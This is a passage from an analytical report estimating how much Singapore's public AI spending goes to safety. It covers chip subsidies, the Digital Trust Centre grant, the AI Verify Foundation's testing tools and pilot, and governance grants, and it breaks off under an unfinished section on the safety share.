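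These accounts show that support for companies could easily exceed all the chip research money in the table. But they combine figures for different countries, and Micron's amount depends on memory prices. It is also unclear how much tax Singapore gave up, since it would have collected little from Micron's factories if the company had built them elsewhere without the incentives. The safety share should therefore leave out the incentives, with a note that state support for chips is higher than the published research budgets.

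### Why the S$30 billion is company money

The largest figure in reports on Singapore's chip industry is more than S$30 billion of investment in four years. EDB reported that Tan See Leng, the minister in charge of science and technology, told Parliament in March 2026 that research funding had helped to attract this investment "from semiconductor companies". The Online Citizen also calls it private investment.

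Other versions of the S$30 billion figure are easier to misread. In a press release, NTUC LearningHub, SGInnovate and SSIA, which represents the chip industry, mention "semiconductor investments" without saying whose money it is. The next sentences cite the S$37 billion research plan and the S$800 million chip programme, both publicly funded, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the S$30 billion is public too.

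EDB's usual statistics support the minister's wording. EDB's *Year-In-Review* defines fixed asset investment as what a company adds to its own facilities, equipment and machinery, and reports S$13.5 billion of it across all industries in 2024. Chip investment of S$30 billion over four years averages S$7.5 billion a year, which fits within a total of that size. A chip subsidy of S$7.5 billion a year would be about as much as the RIE2030 plan spends a year on research in all fields.

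Micron plans to invest US$24 billion, or about S$31 billion, in one new factory over a decade, according to EDB's *What makes Singapore a prime location for semiconductor companies driving innovation*. This plan alone is about as big as the four-year figure, so that figure probably leaves out much of it.

The Digital Trust Centre's S$50 million comes to about S$1 for every S$600 of Micron's S$30 billion investment. This ratio has little meaning because the government can't move Micron's money into a safety institute, and a smaller factory would not leave the state with more to spend on testing AI. A comparison that includes private investment would also have to include private safety work, such as what AI companies in Singapore spend on testing their own models.

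The public share of the S$30 billion would be a fair comparison, but its size is unknown. If the state had covered 10% of the investment, the lowest rate under the Refundable Investment Credit, the cost would be S$3 billion, which is more than the high total for AI. But the credit dates only from 2024 and not every project receives it, so this figure illustrates the scale and is not an estimate.

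### The case for counting chips

AI depends on chips, and the state's newest chip programmes are partly a response to demand from AI. A*STAR justifies the S$800 million programme on the grounds that better packaging and photonics make chips faster and more power-efficient, which matters more as AI systems grow. Packaging is also the first task of the S$500 million plant. These two programmes make up more than three quarters of the money in the table.

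Packaging matters because an AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory reduces the delay by stacking memory chips and placing them next to the processor. Micron is building a plant in Singapore to package this memory and expects the plant to add meaningfully to its supply in 2027, according to I-Connect007's *Micron Breaks Ground on Advanced Wafer Fabrication Facility in Singapore*. Photonics addresses a similar problem between machines by using light, which can move data around a data centre with less energy than electrical signals. In November 2025 GlobalFoundries bought Advanced Micro Foundry, a Singapore company that specialises in photonics.

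Leaving chips out also makes the comparison depend on how spending is labelled. If the government buys an Nvidia chip for a supercomputer, that counts as capability spending, but funding research that makes the next generation of such chips faster doesn't, even though the research could have a greater effect on AI. Some chip research clearly fits the definition of capability spending, which includes money meant to make AI more powerful.

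### The case against

Much of what the industry makes has little to do with AI. GlobalFoundries had revenue of US$6.8 billion in 2025, according to Futu's *GlobalFoundries*, a machine-written summary of the company's annual report. Chips for phones and similar devices brought in US$2.68 billion of that, and chips for cars US$1.41 billion. Communications equipment and data centres together brought in US$745 million, or about 11% of revenue.

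The research money also supports technologies with uses outside AI. Power electronics can reduce the energy that data centres use, but A*STAR also lists electric vehicle charging as a purpose. Flat optics are useful for cameras and sensors. It would be odd to count research that improves car chargers as AI spending just because the same technology also works in servers.

State support for chips is also much older than the current interest in AI. The law behind the Pioneer Certificate dates from 1967, and EDB signed its loan to GlobalFoundries more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Singapore would very likely support an industry that produces close to 7% of its economic output even without the AI boom. This argument works well for the tax incentives but less well for the RIE2030 programme, which the government designed during that boom and justifies partly by citing it.

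Most of the AI pledges are meant to give people and companies in Singapore better AI, while chip support is mainly meant to bring jobs, exports and tax revenue. Chip support would serve that purpose equally well if none of the chips were used for AI. Singapore's chip makers also sell to the whole world, so a memory chip packaged in Singapore is likely to end up in a data centre abroad.

### How much of the output serves AI

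The company figures aren't enough to calculate an AI share for the whole country. GlobalFoundries' 11% is the closest figure, but it covers the company's factories worldwide and includes communications equipment and data centres that don't run AI. AI chips sold to those markets must therefore make up less than 11% of its revenue, though some of its other chips may end up in AI devices. Micron's AI share is probably much higher. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, attributes the company's record results to the value of memory "in the AI era", but its Singapore plant for high-bandwidth memory has yet to make its main contribution.

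Counting a precise percentage of the chip money would make the result look more reliable than it is, because the result depends almost entirely on the percentage chosen. Counting 11% of the S$1.66 billion in the table would add about S$180 million to capability spending, or 9% of the middle total, while counting all of it would add 83%. A percentage taken from one company's sales is weak evidence of what public research is for.

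The safety share should be reported twice. The main figure should leave chips out, because the AI pledges are explicitly for AI, while most chip support has a wider purpose. The second figure should include all S$1.66 billion of published chip research money, as an upper limit on what that research contributes to AI. If only part of that money serves AI, the true share is between the two figures.

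## Working out how much of the Digital Trust Centre is AI safety

The Digital Trust Centre's S$50 million grant is the largest published sum on the safety side of the comparison, but the government doesn't appear to have published how much of it goes to AI safety. Judging from the centre's list of funded projects, roughly S$20 million probably does, with a plausible range of S$8 million to S$30 million.

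### From a promise in 2021 to a grant in 2022

Singapore announced the money on 14 July 2021, almost three years before it had an AI safety institute. Teo (2021), in *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference*, promised "another $50 million over the next five years" for digital trust. She first discussed data breaches, hacking and identity theft, which had made people wary of doing business online, and then growing distrust of AI. IMDA's *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million Over Next Five Years* (2021) lists three areas of work: privacy, digital identity, and testing that digital products are safe and trustworthy.

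On 1 June 2022, IMDA appointed Nanyang Technological University to set up a national centre with S$50 million from the RIE2025 research budget, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022). This was very likely the same S$50 million promised in 2021, since EDB mentions the earlier promise in its account of the new centre. Adding the two announcements together would count the money twice.

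The five-year grant began in October 2022 and ends on 30 September 2027, more than a year later than if the five years had run from Teo's speech in July 2021. The centre opened in November 2022.

Some secondary sources also get the currency wrong. Digital Watch's *NTU to set up US$50m centre to advance digital trust technologies* gives the sum in US dollars. At late 2026 exchange rates, US$50 million would be about S$64 million, so the mistake overstates the S$50 million grant by about S$14 million, more than a quarter.

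### What the grant was for before the safety role

The Digital Trust Centre works on trust technology, which it divides into four areas. The first, trusted analysis, lets organisations learn from sensitive data without revealing it. With federated learning, for example, two hospitals could train a shared model to detect a disease by exchanging model updates instead of patient records. Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer do calculations on data while it stays encrypted.

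Trusted identity covers ways to prove who someone is online. Trusted compute includes ways to check that a distant computer has done a task correctly, such as counting the votes in an electronic election. The fourth area, trusted accreditation, develops tests for digital products, including tests of whether an AI system treats people fairly.

The centre planned to spend the grant on training researchers and engineers, funding research at universities and public institutes, and helping companies adopt the technology through its own engineers and a second set of grants, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The government set a target of training at least 100 people. It also wanted a sandbox, a protected computing environment where companies could try out ways of sharing data.

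So the grant covered some AI testing from the start, within one of its four areas, and the money spent on that testing counts as safety spending even for the years before the centre became a safety institute.

Privacy research is harder to classify. It can reduce harm from AI, since a model trained on medical records may reveal them. But much of the centre's privacy work is meant to let organisations pool data they couldn't otherwise share, which gives AI developers more to train on and is closer to capability spending. The Government of Singapore treats it similarly in the May 2026 strategy update. The chapter on data mentions the centre's support for research right after describing a sandbox for privacy technology, while the chapter that covers AI safety doesn't mention the centre. The estimate below therefore excludes privacy research.

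### The designation in May 2024

On 22 May 2024 the centre took on the role of safety institute, with a remit ranging from testing to governance. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists six technical research topics. Researchers would look for ways to stop models from producing harmful content, use one language model to attack another to expose its weaknesses, and build automatic safety tests for models that produce text, images or speech. Two more topics are telling human work from AI work and tracing harmful material to its creator, for example through watermarks, which are hidden marks in the output. The sixth is giving language models specialist knowledge of particular fields. This would mainly make models more useful, so the institute's agenda includes some capability research.

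The Digital Trust Centre probably received no new money when it was designated Singapore's AI safety institute. NTU's notice of the designation and IMDA's description of the institute mention no new sum, and in November 2026 the centre still named only the original grant as its funding. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) promises stronger AI testing and safety capabilities but gives no figure. The government usually announces new AI funding, and the ministry published the cost of a S$7 million master's programme less than three months before the designation. The government would probably have announced a new budget for the safety institute too.

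This isn't proof, because IMDA could have added money from its own budget without saying so. But if the grant stayed the same size, whatever the centre spends on its new role comes out of the money for privacy, identity and its other original work.

### Sorting the 17 funded projects

The best evidence on the split comes from two rounds of grants. The first was for research at universities and public institutes. Applications opened on 30 June 2023, and the centre planned to announce the winners that November, six months before the designation. Each project could receive up to S$2 million, including an allowance for overheads, over a maximum of three years, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *Research Grant Call*. Most of the topics concerned privacy, identity and secure computing. Only one topic, trusted accreditation, covered testing AI models for problems such as bias and hallucination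 (producing false statements as if they were facts).

The second round opened on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the designation, and offered up to S$1 million for 12 months. IMDA's *Digital Trust Centre (DTC Singapore) Innovation Grant Call* (2024) required every team to include a company. The companies had to contribute staff, but only the universities and institutes received the money. The call has a new heading, "Safe AI", for the dangers that the most advanced models pose to society. Its topics include harmful content, disinformation and value alignment (getting a model to act on the values people want it to have).

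The Digital Trust Centre's *Grant Calls* names 17 winning projects in two lists, one of nine and one of eight, but doesn't show which list belongs to which round or how much each project received. The list of nine very likely belongs to the research round, because NTU confirms that one of the nine, on the risks of image generators, received a research grant. The list of eight contains mostly practical applications, such as a system for monitoring incidents in preschools. If so, the nine projects could receive at most S$18 million in total and the eight at most S$8 million.

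The table sorts the projects by title, which is crude but the best method available. The last column assumes every project received the maximum.

| Topic | Research projects | Innovation projects | Maximum funding (S$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, false or unreliable AI behaviour | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Fairness and explainability of AI | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Verifiable computation | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Privacy and data sharing | 2 | 4 | 8 |
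| Digital identity and blockchain | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **9** | **8** | **26** |

The five projects in the first row are the clearest cases of AI safety. One aims to reduce hallucination, another to detect toxic or biased output from image generators, and a third to verify systems that learn by trial and error. The other two, from the innovation round, are a safeguarding method for large models and a framework in which several parties evaluate an AI system's safety.

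The two projects in the second row also fit the definition of safety spending, though less directly. One tests AI systems for prejudice and repairs them. The other evaluates methods for explaining why a model gave a particular answer. Such explanations can help people find dangerous errors, but they can also be used only to make a product easier to sell.

Verifiable computation is the most doubtful case. The institute lists it among six research projects relevant to its work, explaining briefly that it could "enhance" large language models. The title, *Verifiable computation in the face of malicious adversaries*, suggests research on checking the work of untrusted computers in general. The other five are the projects in the table's first two rows.

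Titles can also make projects sound more like AI safety than they are. The title of one innovation project refers to "trusted AI" for shipping, but the project's purpose is to predict ships' fuel use without pooling the underlying data. It therefore counts as data sharing.

The designation didn't obviously shift the grants towards safety. Five of the nine research projects concern AI safety, or six by the institute's count, but the centre very likely chose all nine before the designation in May 2024. Only two of the eight innovation projects concern AI safety, although "Safe AI" was one of that round's topics. Innovation projects must have a company partner, which may explain part of the difference, since many companies have data they want to share safely and few build large models.

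### The other half of the grant

If the projects received S$26 million at most, at least S$24 million remains for staff, training, the sandbox and everything else. Much of that money seems to support the centre's original purposes. In 2024 the centre offered grant winners help from a pool of engineers with skills in web services, network programming, software engineering, cloud computing and privacy technology. The list didn't include AI testing, though a software engineer could help build a testing tool.

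Lam Kwok Yan, who runs both the centre and the institute, has a similar background. The Digital Trust Centre's *Our People* describes him as a cybersecurity researcher who has worked with police forces, regulators and banks. He directed SCRIPTS, a research centre for privacy technology, from 2018 to 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's profile *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025). The three doctoral students featured on the Digital Trust Centre's home page all held scholarships from both it and SCRIPTS. One describes work on privacy in trusted AI, which lies on the border between the two fields.

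The safety role has, however, created work for the staff. The Singapore AI Safety Institute runs joint tests with other countries' institutes, holds workshops and red-teaming challenges in the region, and studies "cognitive offloading", in which people leave their thinking to an AI system.

The centre's events also suggest a gradual change towards AI safety. The Digital Trust Centre's *News & Events* lists a session on the definition of trust technology in January 2023 and a workshop on safety and privacy problems in AI in January 2026. *The Third International Symposium on Digital Trust*, the centre's programme for a conference in May 2026, lists AI safety first among the topics. But most of the events are talks that the centre lists only by the visitor's name, so they can't be used to calculate what percentage of its work is AI safety. A headcount for the institute would help much more,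 but the centre doesn't appear to publish one.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The low estimate of S$8 million counts only the five projects that are most clearly AI safety, at their maximum funding, and nothing from the rest of the grant. It would be right if IMDA paid for the institute's testing and the centre's own staff worked almost entirely on other subjects. That seems unlikely, because IMDA relies on the centre for the technical work.

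The middle estimate is S$20 million. It adds the fairness and explainability projects, which brings the project money to S$12 million, and S$8 million for staff and other costs. Assuming the centre spends the remaining S$24 million evenly over 60 months, S$16 million falls in the roughly 40 months after the designation, and the estimate counts half of that as AI safety. The half is a guess, because the centre has had two jobs since May 2024 and there is no public evidence of which one takes more of its time.

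The high estimate is S$30 million. It includes the verifiable computation project and treats all S$16 million of other spending after the designation as AI safety. A higher estimate would have to count privacy and identity research, or general costs from before the designation. The full S$50 million is the upper limit, but it is a poor estimate because at least ten of the 17 projects are mainly about something other than AI safety.

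| Part of the grant (S$ million) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded projects | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Staff, training and other costs | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| **Total for AI safety** | **8** | **20** | **30** |
| Share of the S$50 million | 16% | 40% | 60% |

The projects may have received less than the maximum, but any money that didn't go to them was available for other costs. If the average award was half the maximum, the low estimate drops to S$4 million, the middle one falls only to about S$18 million, and the high one rises to about S$32 million. The middle estimate depends much more on the guess about staff time. Assigning a quarter of that S$16 million to safety would give a total of S$16 million, and assigning three quarters would give S$24 million.

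The middle estimate averages S$4 million a year over the five years of the grant. Actual spending on safety was presumably lower at first and higher after 2024.

### Safety work outside the grant

The grant funds the centre, which leads the institute's research, but IMDA does the institute's policy and international work itself. IMDA and the centre work together on technical testing. Foreign agreements follow the same division. In Singapore's agreement with the United Kingdom, IMDA is the responsible agency and the centre is the designated institute, according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*.

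IMDA's own staff costs presumably come from its general budget and not from the S$50 million. There is no published figure for them, but even a fairly small team could change the total a great deal. For example, 20 officials working full time on AI safety at a cost of S$150,000 each would cost S$3 million a year, three quarters of the middle estimate for the centre. Both the number of officials and the cost of each are invented for illustration.

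The newest partnerships add to this work outside the grant. In June 2026 IMDA agreed to work with Microsoft on the safety of advanced AI, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026). On 14 October the digital ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Koh (2026) reports in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* that the two sides will hold technical exchanges to evaluate Anthropic's models, though Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased ones. Koh mentions no payment by either side, but the agreement will take up the time of officials and possibly of the centre's researchers.

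Private money also supports research at the centre. A German foundation gave €2 million (S$2.9 million) for eight doctoral scholarships in a programme on safe AI in construction, according to *Building resilient cities with safe AI* (Ong, 2026). One of the programme's three research areas is about making AI agents on building projects transparent and accountable. The other two apply AI to carbon emissions, prefabricated construction and urban heat, so much of this "safe AI" programme is not safety research under the definition used here. Mastercard and the payments company Ant International also run joint laboratories with the university. The estimate excludes these contributions, just as the capability totals exclude private investment.

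### After September 2027

The government doesn't appear to have announced what will happen when the grant ends. Most of the project funding should run out before then. The innovation projects were due to start in February 2025 and last a year, and the research projects were due to start from December 2023 and last up to three years. Unless some started late or received extensions, nearly all will have finished by early 2027. Without a new round of grants, the centre would then spend what is left of the S$50 million mainly on its own staff, training and facilities.

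A renewal seems likely. RIE2030 includes the centre in its S$1.2 billion digital economy sector, and another S$50 million would take up about 4% of that sum. The government is also signing new testing agreements, which would be odd if it planned to let its safety institute close within a year. But inclusion in the plan does not guarantee the centre a particular budget, and it could continue with more or less money than it has now.

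Future safety research may also take place outside the Digital Trust Centre. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo describes the government's commitment to safety research as part of the national AI research plan, under the heading of responsible AI. The Digital Trust Centre's university could host one of the plan's new research centres, but it could also lose research funding to another institution while keeping the title of safety institute.

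The 2024 pledge and the research plan both run longer than the grant, so there is no published safety grant to compare with their last two or three years. Assuming a renewal at S$10 million a year would allow a comparison, but it would count money that the government has not yet promised.

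## Adding AI Verify and other safety money

Other public bodies and programmes in Singapore also work on making AI safer, besides the Digital Trust Centre. The AI Verify Foundation builds free tools for testing AI, the AI research plan pays for work on "responsible AI", and the national programme AI Singapore funds research on AI governance. None has a published total for safety that can be added to the count. The estimates for the Digital Trust Centre (S$8 million, S$20 million and S$30 million) therefore remain the totals for AI safety, and true spending is probably higher.

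### The AI Verify Foundation and its members

Teo announced the foundation on 7 June 2023, according to PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). It is a not-for-profit company that IMDA wholly owns, and its mission includes developing tests and persuading more organisations to use them, according to AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation*. The business directory scam.sg, in its entry *AI Verify Foundation Ltd*, lists it as a company limited by guarantee, a form without shares that many non-profits use.

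According to AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, IMDA and the country's data protection commission released a first version of the AI Verify software in May 2022, after consulting companies such as DBS, Google and Singapore Airlines, and made the code public in June 2023. Anyone can use the code for free or build it into their own products. Some public spending on AI Verify therefore came before the foundation existed and before the Digital Trust Centre's grant began.

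Companies can join the foundation as general or premier members. It started with more than 60 general members. In its 2024/25 annual report, IMDA counted 200 member companies, three times as many as a year earlier (IMDA's *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future*). The nine current premier members are IMDA and eight companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

Each premier member appoints one person to a committee that guides the foundation's strategy and the development of its tools. The committee decides by majority vote if it can't reach consensus, so the eight companies could outvote IMDA on which tests to build next, even though some of them sell the kind of AI that the tests examine. But the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter gives members no rights under company law, so IMDA keeps control of the foundation itself.

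### How the tools test a system

The original AI Verify toolkit tests traditional AI, such as a model that sorts or scores cases, for fairness, explainability and robustness. It compares the model's inputs with its outputs and doesn't examine the model's inner workings.

Suppose a bank uses such a model to decide on loans. To test fairness, the bank could run the model on past applications from people who repaid. If the model approves 90% of the men and 80% of the women, it rejects creditworthy women at twice the rate of creditworthy men. To test explainability, the bank checks which details influenced the decisions most. If the postcode matters more than income, the model may be judging people by their neighbourhood. To test robustness, the bank changes the applications slightly, for example by adding a typing error, and checks whether the decisions change.

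The framework behind the toolkit has 11 principles, and these three tests cover only some of them. Others, such as accountability and human oversight, depend on how the bank is run, so the bank has to check its procedures as well as its software. In April 2025 the foundation added Veritas, a set of tests for financial firms, so that banks could use the same toolkit to meet the financial regulator's testing requirements.

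Language models need different tests because they can produce almost any text. The foundation launched Project Moonshot, a tool for benchmarking and red teaming them, in May 2024. One sample benchmark question about local facts is whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. The correct answer is "false" because nasi lemak is a Malay dish.

Moonshot's method includes confidence intervals, which show how far a score could be off by chance. If a chatbot answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, its true accuracy is probably between 89% and 98%. A company that can accept errors in at most 5% of answers would need to ask many more questions before relying on that result. Under this method, testers also read the failed answers, since one dangerous answer can matter more than ten trivial errors.

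According to IMDA, users had downloaded Moonshot more than 30,000 times by 2025, and Microsoft had built Moonshot's red-teaming modules into its own testing tool, PyRIT. Microsoft's adoption is good evidence that the software is useful. The downloads are weaker evidence because they don't show how many people ran a test or fixed a fault they found.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 the foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a trial of outside testing. It paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and the systems covered ten industries. The firms tested the systems in March and April, and the foundation published the results on 29 May, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* (2025).

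AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists five rules for taking part. The system had to include at least one language model or a model that also handles other media, and it had to be in use or about to go into use. The testing had to be technical rather than a review of paperwork, and it had to cover the whole application, not just the model inside it. The testers had to come from a different organisation from the one that built or used the application.

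The fourth rule separates the pilot from much of the work of AI safety institutes, which often test the models themselves. The foundation argues that a good model can still be part of a bad product. A company may connect it to an outdated database, for example, and each connection adds another place where something can go wrong. The acceptable error rate also depends on the use, since an internal helpdesk can tolerate mistakes that a clinic can't. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* reports that fifteen of the applications used a language model to summarise text and ten were chatbots that could hold a longer conversation.

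One participant, Changi General Hospital, has a tool that summarises reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, then uses American medical guidelines to recommend what should happen next. Its recommendations cover the monitoring of polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A wrong recommendation could mean a patient comes back too late.

The hospital worked with SoftServe, a consulting firm. The team ran the tool on anonymised reports and scored its output for safety, accuracy and agreement with clinical standards, using measures it had developed with medical experts. IMDA concludes that language models could safely support these decisions and free up consultation time. Its short account doesn't include an error rate or the number of reports tested, so it is more useful as an example of how such a test works than as evidence that the tool is safe.

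The pilot's main finding was that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to The Straits Times. Free software therefore removes only part of the cost of a test if a doctor still has to decide which mistakes are dangerous. AI has improved a great deal since May 2025, so testers may now be able to automate more of the work. The organisations also volunteered for the pilot, and a company with a badly flawed product would have had little reason to join.

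The pilot led to a set of voluntary guidelines, the Starter Kit. The draft covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, data leaks, and attacks through cleverly worded prompts (AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*). The foundation's current list adds bias in decision making. In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which still matches companies with testers.

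### Is testing just a way to sell more AI?

A serious objection to counting any of this as safety spending is that companies can sell more AI if customers trust it, so public money for testing could really be support for the AI industry.

The government's own documents support the objection. The foundation's first reason for the pilot was that generative AI could greatly benefit the economy if organisations adopted it at scale. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* lists growing the market for outside testing among the pilot's purposes. The sandbox is meant to reduce barriers to adoption, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). IMDA's *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024) makes the business case for responsible AI and warns against guidelines that unintentionally restrict innovation.

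Some members, such as Advai, also have a direct commercial interest in testing. Advai describes itself in AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say* as a leader in AI safety and security. The foundation openly accepts that testing firms may use the sandbox to win business, particularly if they have already done one test for free.

But a test can reveal a dangerous fault whatever the funder's motive. Crash tests help carmakers sell cars, and they also save lives. If the hospital's tool had told patients with high-risk polyps to come back years later than they should, the test meant to build trust in the tool would have been the best chance to catch the error.

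Testing can find faults, but it doesn't ensure that companies fix them. The Starter Kit is voluntary, and a company in the sandbox can choose to keep regulators out. The tests also focus on whether a particular product is reliable. They are much less useful against dangers from the most powerful models, such as help with cyberattacks, because a product like a hospital's summarising tool would never need to be tested for them.

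It therefore makes sense to count only part of the work, depending on what the money buys. Writing a test for leaks of private data is safety spending, even if a bank later mentions the result in its advertising. Recruiting members and helping testing firms find customers are not. The foundation's programme for accrediting testers is partly safety spending. It checks a firm's technical skill, which should lead to better tests, but it also checks the firm's finances and is meant to make accredited firms more visible in the market.

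The foundation does not break down its spending on these activities, so a cautious count would include none of its public funding in the low estimate, half in the middle one and all in the high one. The half is a rough compromise, like the share of the Digital Trust Centre's staff time in the earlier estimate.

### What the foundation costs

The foundation doesn't appear to publish a separate budget. Its website doesn't give its income, and IMDA's 2024/25 annual report describes the foundation without giving a figure. The charter leaves membership terms to individual agreements and mentions no fee, so it is unclear whether members pay, or how much. The foundation's filed accounts would be the best place to look for a total, and IMDA's financial statements may also contain one.

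Company fees, code from outside programmers and tests that firms run for free wouldn't count in any case, because they are private contributions. Only IMDA's contribution belongs in the comparison.

The state may soon pay for some of the testing too, as the foundation and IMDA are working towards covering part of the fees that companies in the sandbox pay to testers. One criterion will be whether the testing takes place in Singapore, which suggests that the subsidy is partly meant to support a local industry. The foundation does not give an amount.

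There isn't enough evidence to estimate the foundation's budget from staff numbers or fees. Every S$1 million a year that IMDA gave the foundation would add up to about S$4.3 million between June 2023 and September 2027, when the Digital Trust Centre's grant ends. That would raise the middle estimate for safety from S$20 million to about S$22 million, and the high estimate from S$30 million to about S$34 million.

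The foundation would have to cost the state about S$9 million a year to double the middle estimate. That would pay for 60 people at the S$150,000 a year assumed earlier for each IMDA official. This is possible but seems high for an organisation that relies heavily on members and outside programmers. Leaving the foundation out probably makes the safety total too low, but by less than a factor of two.

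### Responsible AI in the research plan

The AI research plan could make a much bigger difference, because responsible AI is one of the four priority areas for its new research centres. Lee describes responsible AI as designing systems that guard against malicious use, such as producing harmful content. That fits the definition of safety spending well.

There will be fewer of these centres than the corporate AI centres that the government has helped to launch, but each will receive more money. Teo expects them to work on difficult, long-term questions and to share their discoveries openly. The government has not published the amount for responsible AI.

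If the S$1 billion were divided equally among the plan's three parts, and the part for fundamental research equally among the four priority areas, responsible AI would get about S$83 million from 2025 to 2030. That is more than four times the middle estimate for the Digital Trust Centre. But nothing suggests that the government divides the money equally, so responsible AI could receive far more or far less.

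The totals therefore include no money for responsible AI, although the work qualifies. This omission is the strongest reason to think the published figures understate Singapore's investment in AI safety.

### Governance research grants

AI Singapore offers smaller grants with clearer terms. Its *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) provides up to S$1.2 million per project for up to three years, starting on 1 January 2026. Up to S$900,000 goes to technical researchers and up to S$300,000 to researchers in the humanities, arts and social sciences. These limits include institutional overheads equal to 30% of research costs, so at most about S$920,000 per project pays for the research itself.

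The call has four themes, which differ in how closely they relate to safety. "Control of agents" is the clearest case because it covers alignment, evaluation and clear responsibility for systems that act on their own. "Discrimination in life opportunities" also counts, for the same reason as the Digital Trust Centre's fairness projects. "Social resilience" is mixed because it includes research on disinformation and dependence on AI, but also on using AI to strengthen communities. The copyright theme is mainly about paying creators fairly for the use of their work, so the count leaves it out.

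The call gives neither a total budget nor a planned number of projects. Funding one project at the maximum amount in each of the two safety themes would cost S$2.4 million, about an eighth of the middle estimate. The AI research plan may also be paying for these grants, since it funds public AI research over the same years. If so, adding them to a future figure for the plan could count the same money twice.

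### Online safety and deepfakes

Online safety overlaps with AI safety, but most of it deals with other problems. In the 2024 financial year, IMDA blocked 152 million suspected scam calls and 44 million suspected scam texts. It also requires large social media services to protect children and report each year on their safeguards. This work would be needed even if nobody used AI, so the count excludes it.

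Research on detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI, fits the definition of safety spending because detection tools reduce harm from AI systems. The Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety does this research, but it also works on misinformation more generally, much of which people write themselves. Only its deepfake work should count as safety spending.

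The totals include no money for this centre, which could be a significant omission because national research centres are expensive, as the Digital Trust Centre's grant shows. A broader definition covering all online safety would also include the centre's whole budget and IMDA's spending on scams and social media. That total would measure digital safety in general and be harder to compare with spending on AI capability.

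### The agreement with Microsoft

IMDA and Microsoft formed a partnership on the safety of advanced AI in June 2026, saying that AI is moving faster than any one organisation can manage alone, CNA reported. The partnership's purpose clearly fits the definition of safety spending, but a partnership is not in itself a public budget. Anything Microsoft contributes is private money, and IMDA's staff time belongs with the agency's other staff costs. The count therefore leaves the agreement out, though it would include any payment from IMDA for research or testing under it.

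The partnership and Microsoft's role in the AI Verify Foundation give IMDA access to expertise that it would struggle to pay for on its own. They also make the agency partly dependent on a company whose products it may need to test.

IMDA's conferences and guidelines are also safety work without a published cost. In 2025 more than 100 experts met in Singapore and agreed on three research priorities: studying the risks of the most advanced models, building safer ones and developing ways to control them. The government was considering a second meeting in January 2026, according to Teo. The 2025 meeting probably cost little compared with a research centre, but it may have influenced how other countries and funders spend their money, and that influence wouldn't appear in a count of Singapore's budget.

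The table shows whether each item qualifies as safety spending. Items marked "included" or "partly included" qualify in full or in part, but only the Digital Trust Centre's estimate adds money to the totals.

| Item | Public money | Period | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety work at the Digital Trust Centre | S$8 million to S$30 million (estimate) | October 2022 to September 2027 | Included |
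| Responsible AI in the research plan | no separate figure | 2025 to 2030 | Included |
| AI Singapore grants on agents and discrimination | up to S$1.2 million per project | from January 2026, up to three years | Included |
| IMDA's safety staff, guidelines and conferences | no separate figure | ongoing | Included |
| AI Verify Foundation, including the pilot and sandbox | no separate figure | from June 2023 | Partly included |
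| AI Singapore grants on social resilience | up to S$1.2 million per project | from January 2026, up to three years | Partly included |
| Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety | not assessed | not assessed | Partly included (deepfakes only) |
| AI Singapore grants on copyright | up to S$1.2 million per project | from January 2026, up to three years | Excluded |
| Measures against scams and harmful social media content | not assessed | ongoing | Excluded |
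| IMDA's agreement with Microsoft | not assessed | from June 2026 | Excluded |

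## Calculating the safety share within Singapore

Based on the estimates so far, the safety share is about 1%, with a range of 0.3% to 2.9%. The calculation starts with the simplest ratio, the Digital Trust Centre's whole grant divided by the 2024 AI pledge, and corrects it step by step.

### Yearly rates

The grant and the pledge each cover five years, so dividing both by five gives yearly rates:

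- Grant: S$50 million ÷ 5 = S$10 million a year
- Pledge: S$1,000 million ÷ 5 = S$200 million a year
- Share: S$10 million ÷ S$200 million = 5%

This matches the 5% given by the two totals. Yearly rates matter more when programmes differ in length, as with the three-year supercomputing grant of S$270 million. That grant is just over a quarter of the pledge in total, but at S$90 million a year it is almost half of the pledge's yearly rate.

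### Matching the periods

The pledge belongs to the budget for fiscal 2024, which ran to March 2025, according to ZDNET's *Singapore looks to accelerate AI development with investment in compute and talent*. If its five years began with that budget, they run from April 2024 to March 2029. The grant started 18 months earlier and ends 18 months earlier, in September 2027. The two therefore overlap for 42 months:

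- Grant money inside the pledge's five years: 3.5 × S$10 million = S$35 million
- Share: S$35 million ÷ S$1,000 million = 3.5%

The share falls from 5% to 3.5% only because the government has not yet promised the centre any money for the last 18 months of the pledge. During the 42 months when the grant and the pledge overlap, the share is still 5% (S$35 million against S$700 million). Renewing the grant at the same rate would bring the five-year share back to 5%, but this calculation counts only the existing grant.

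### Taking out the work that isn't AI safety

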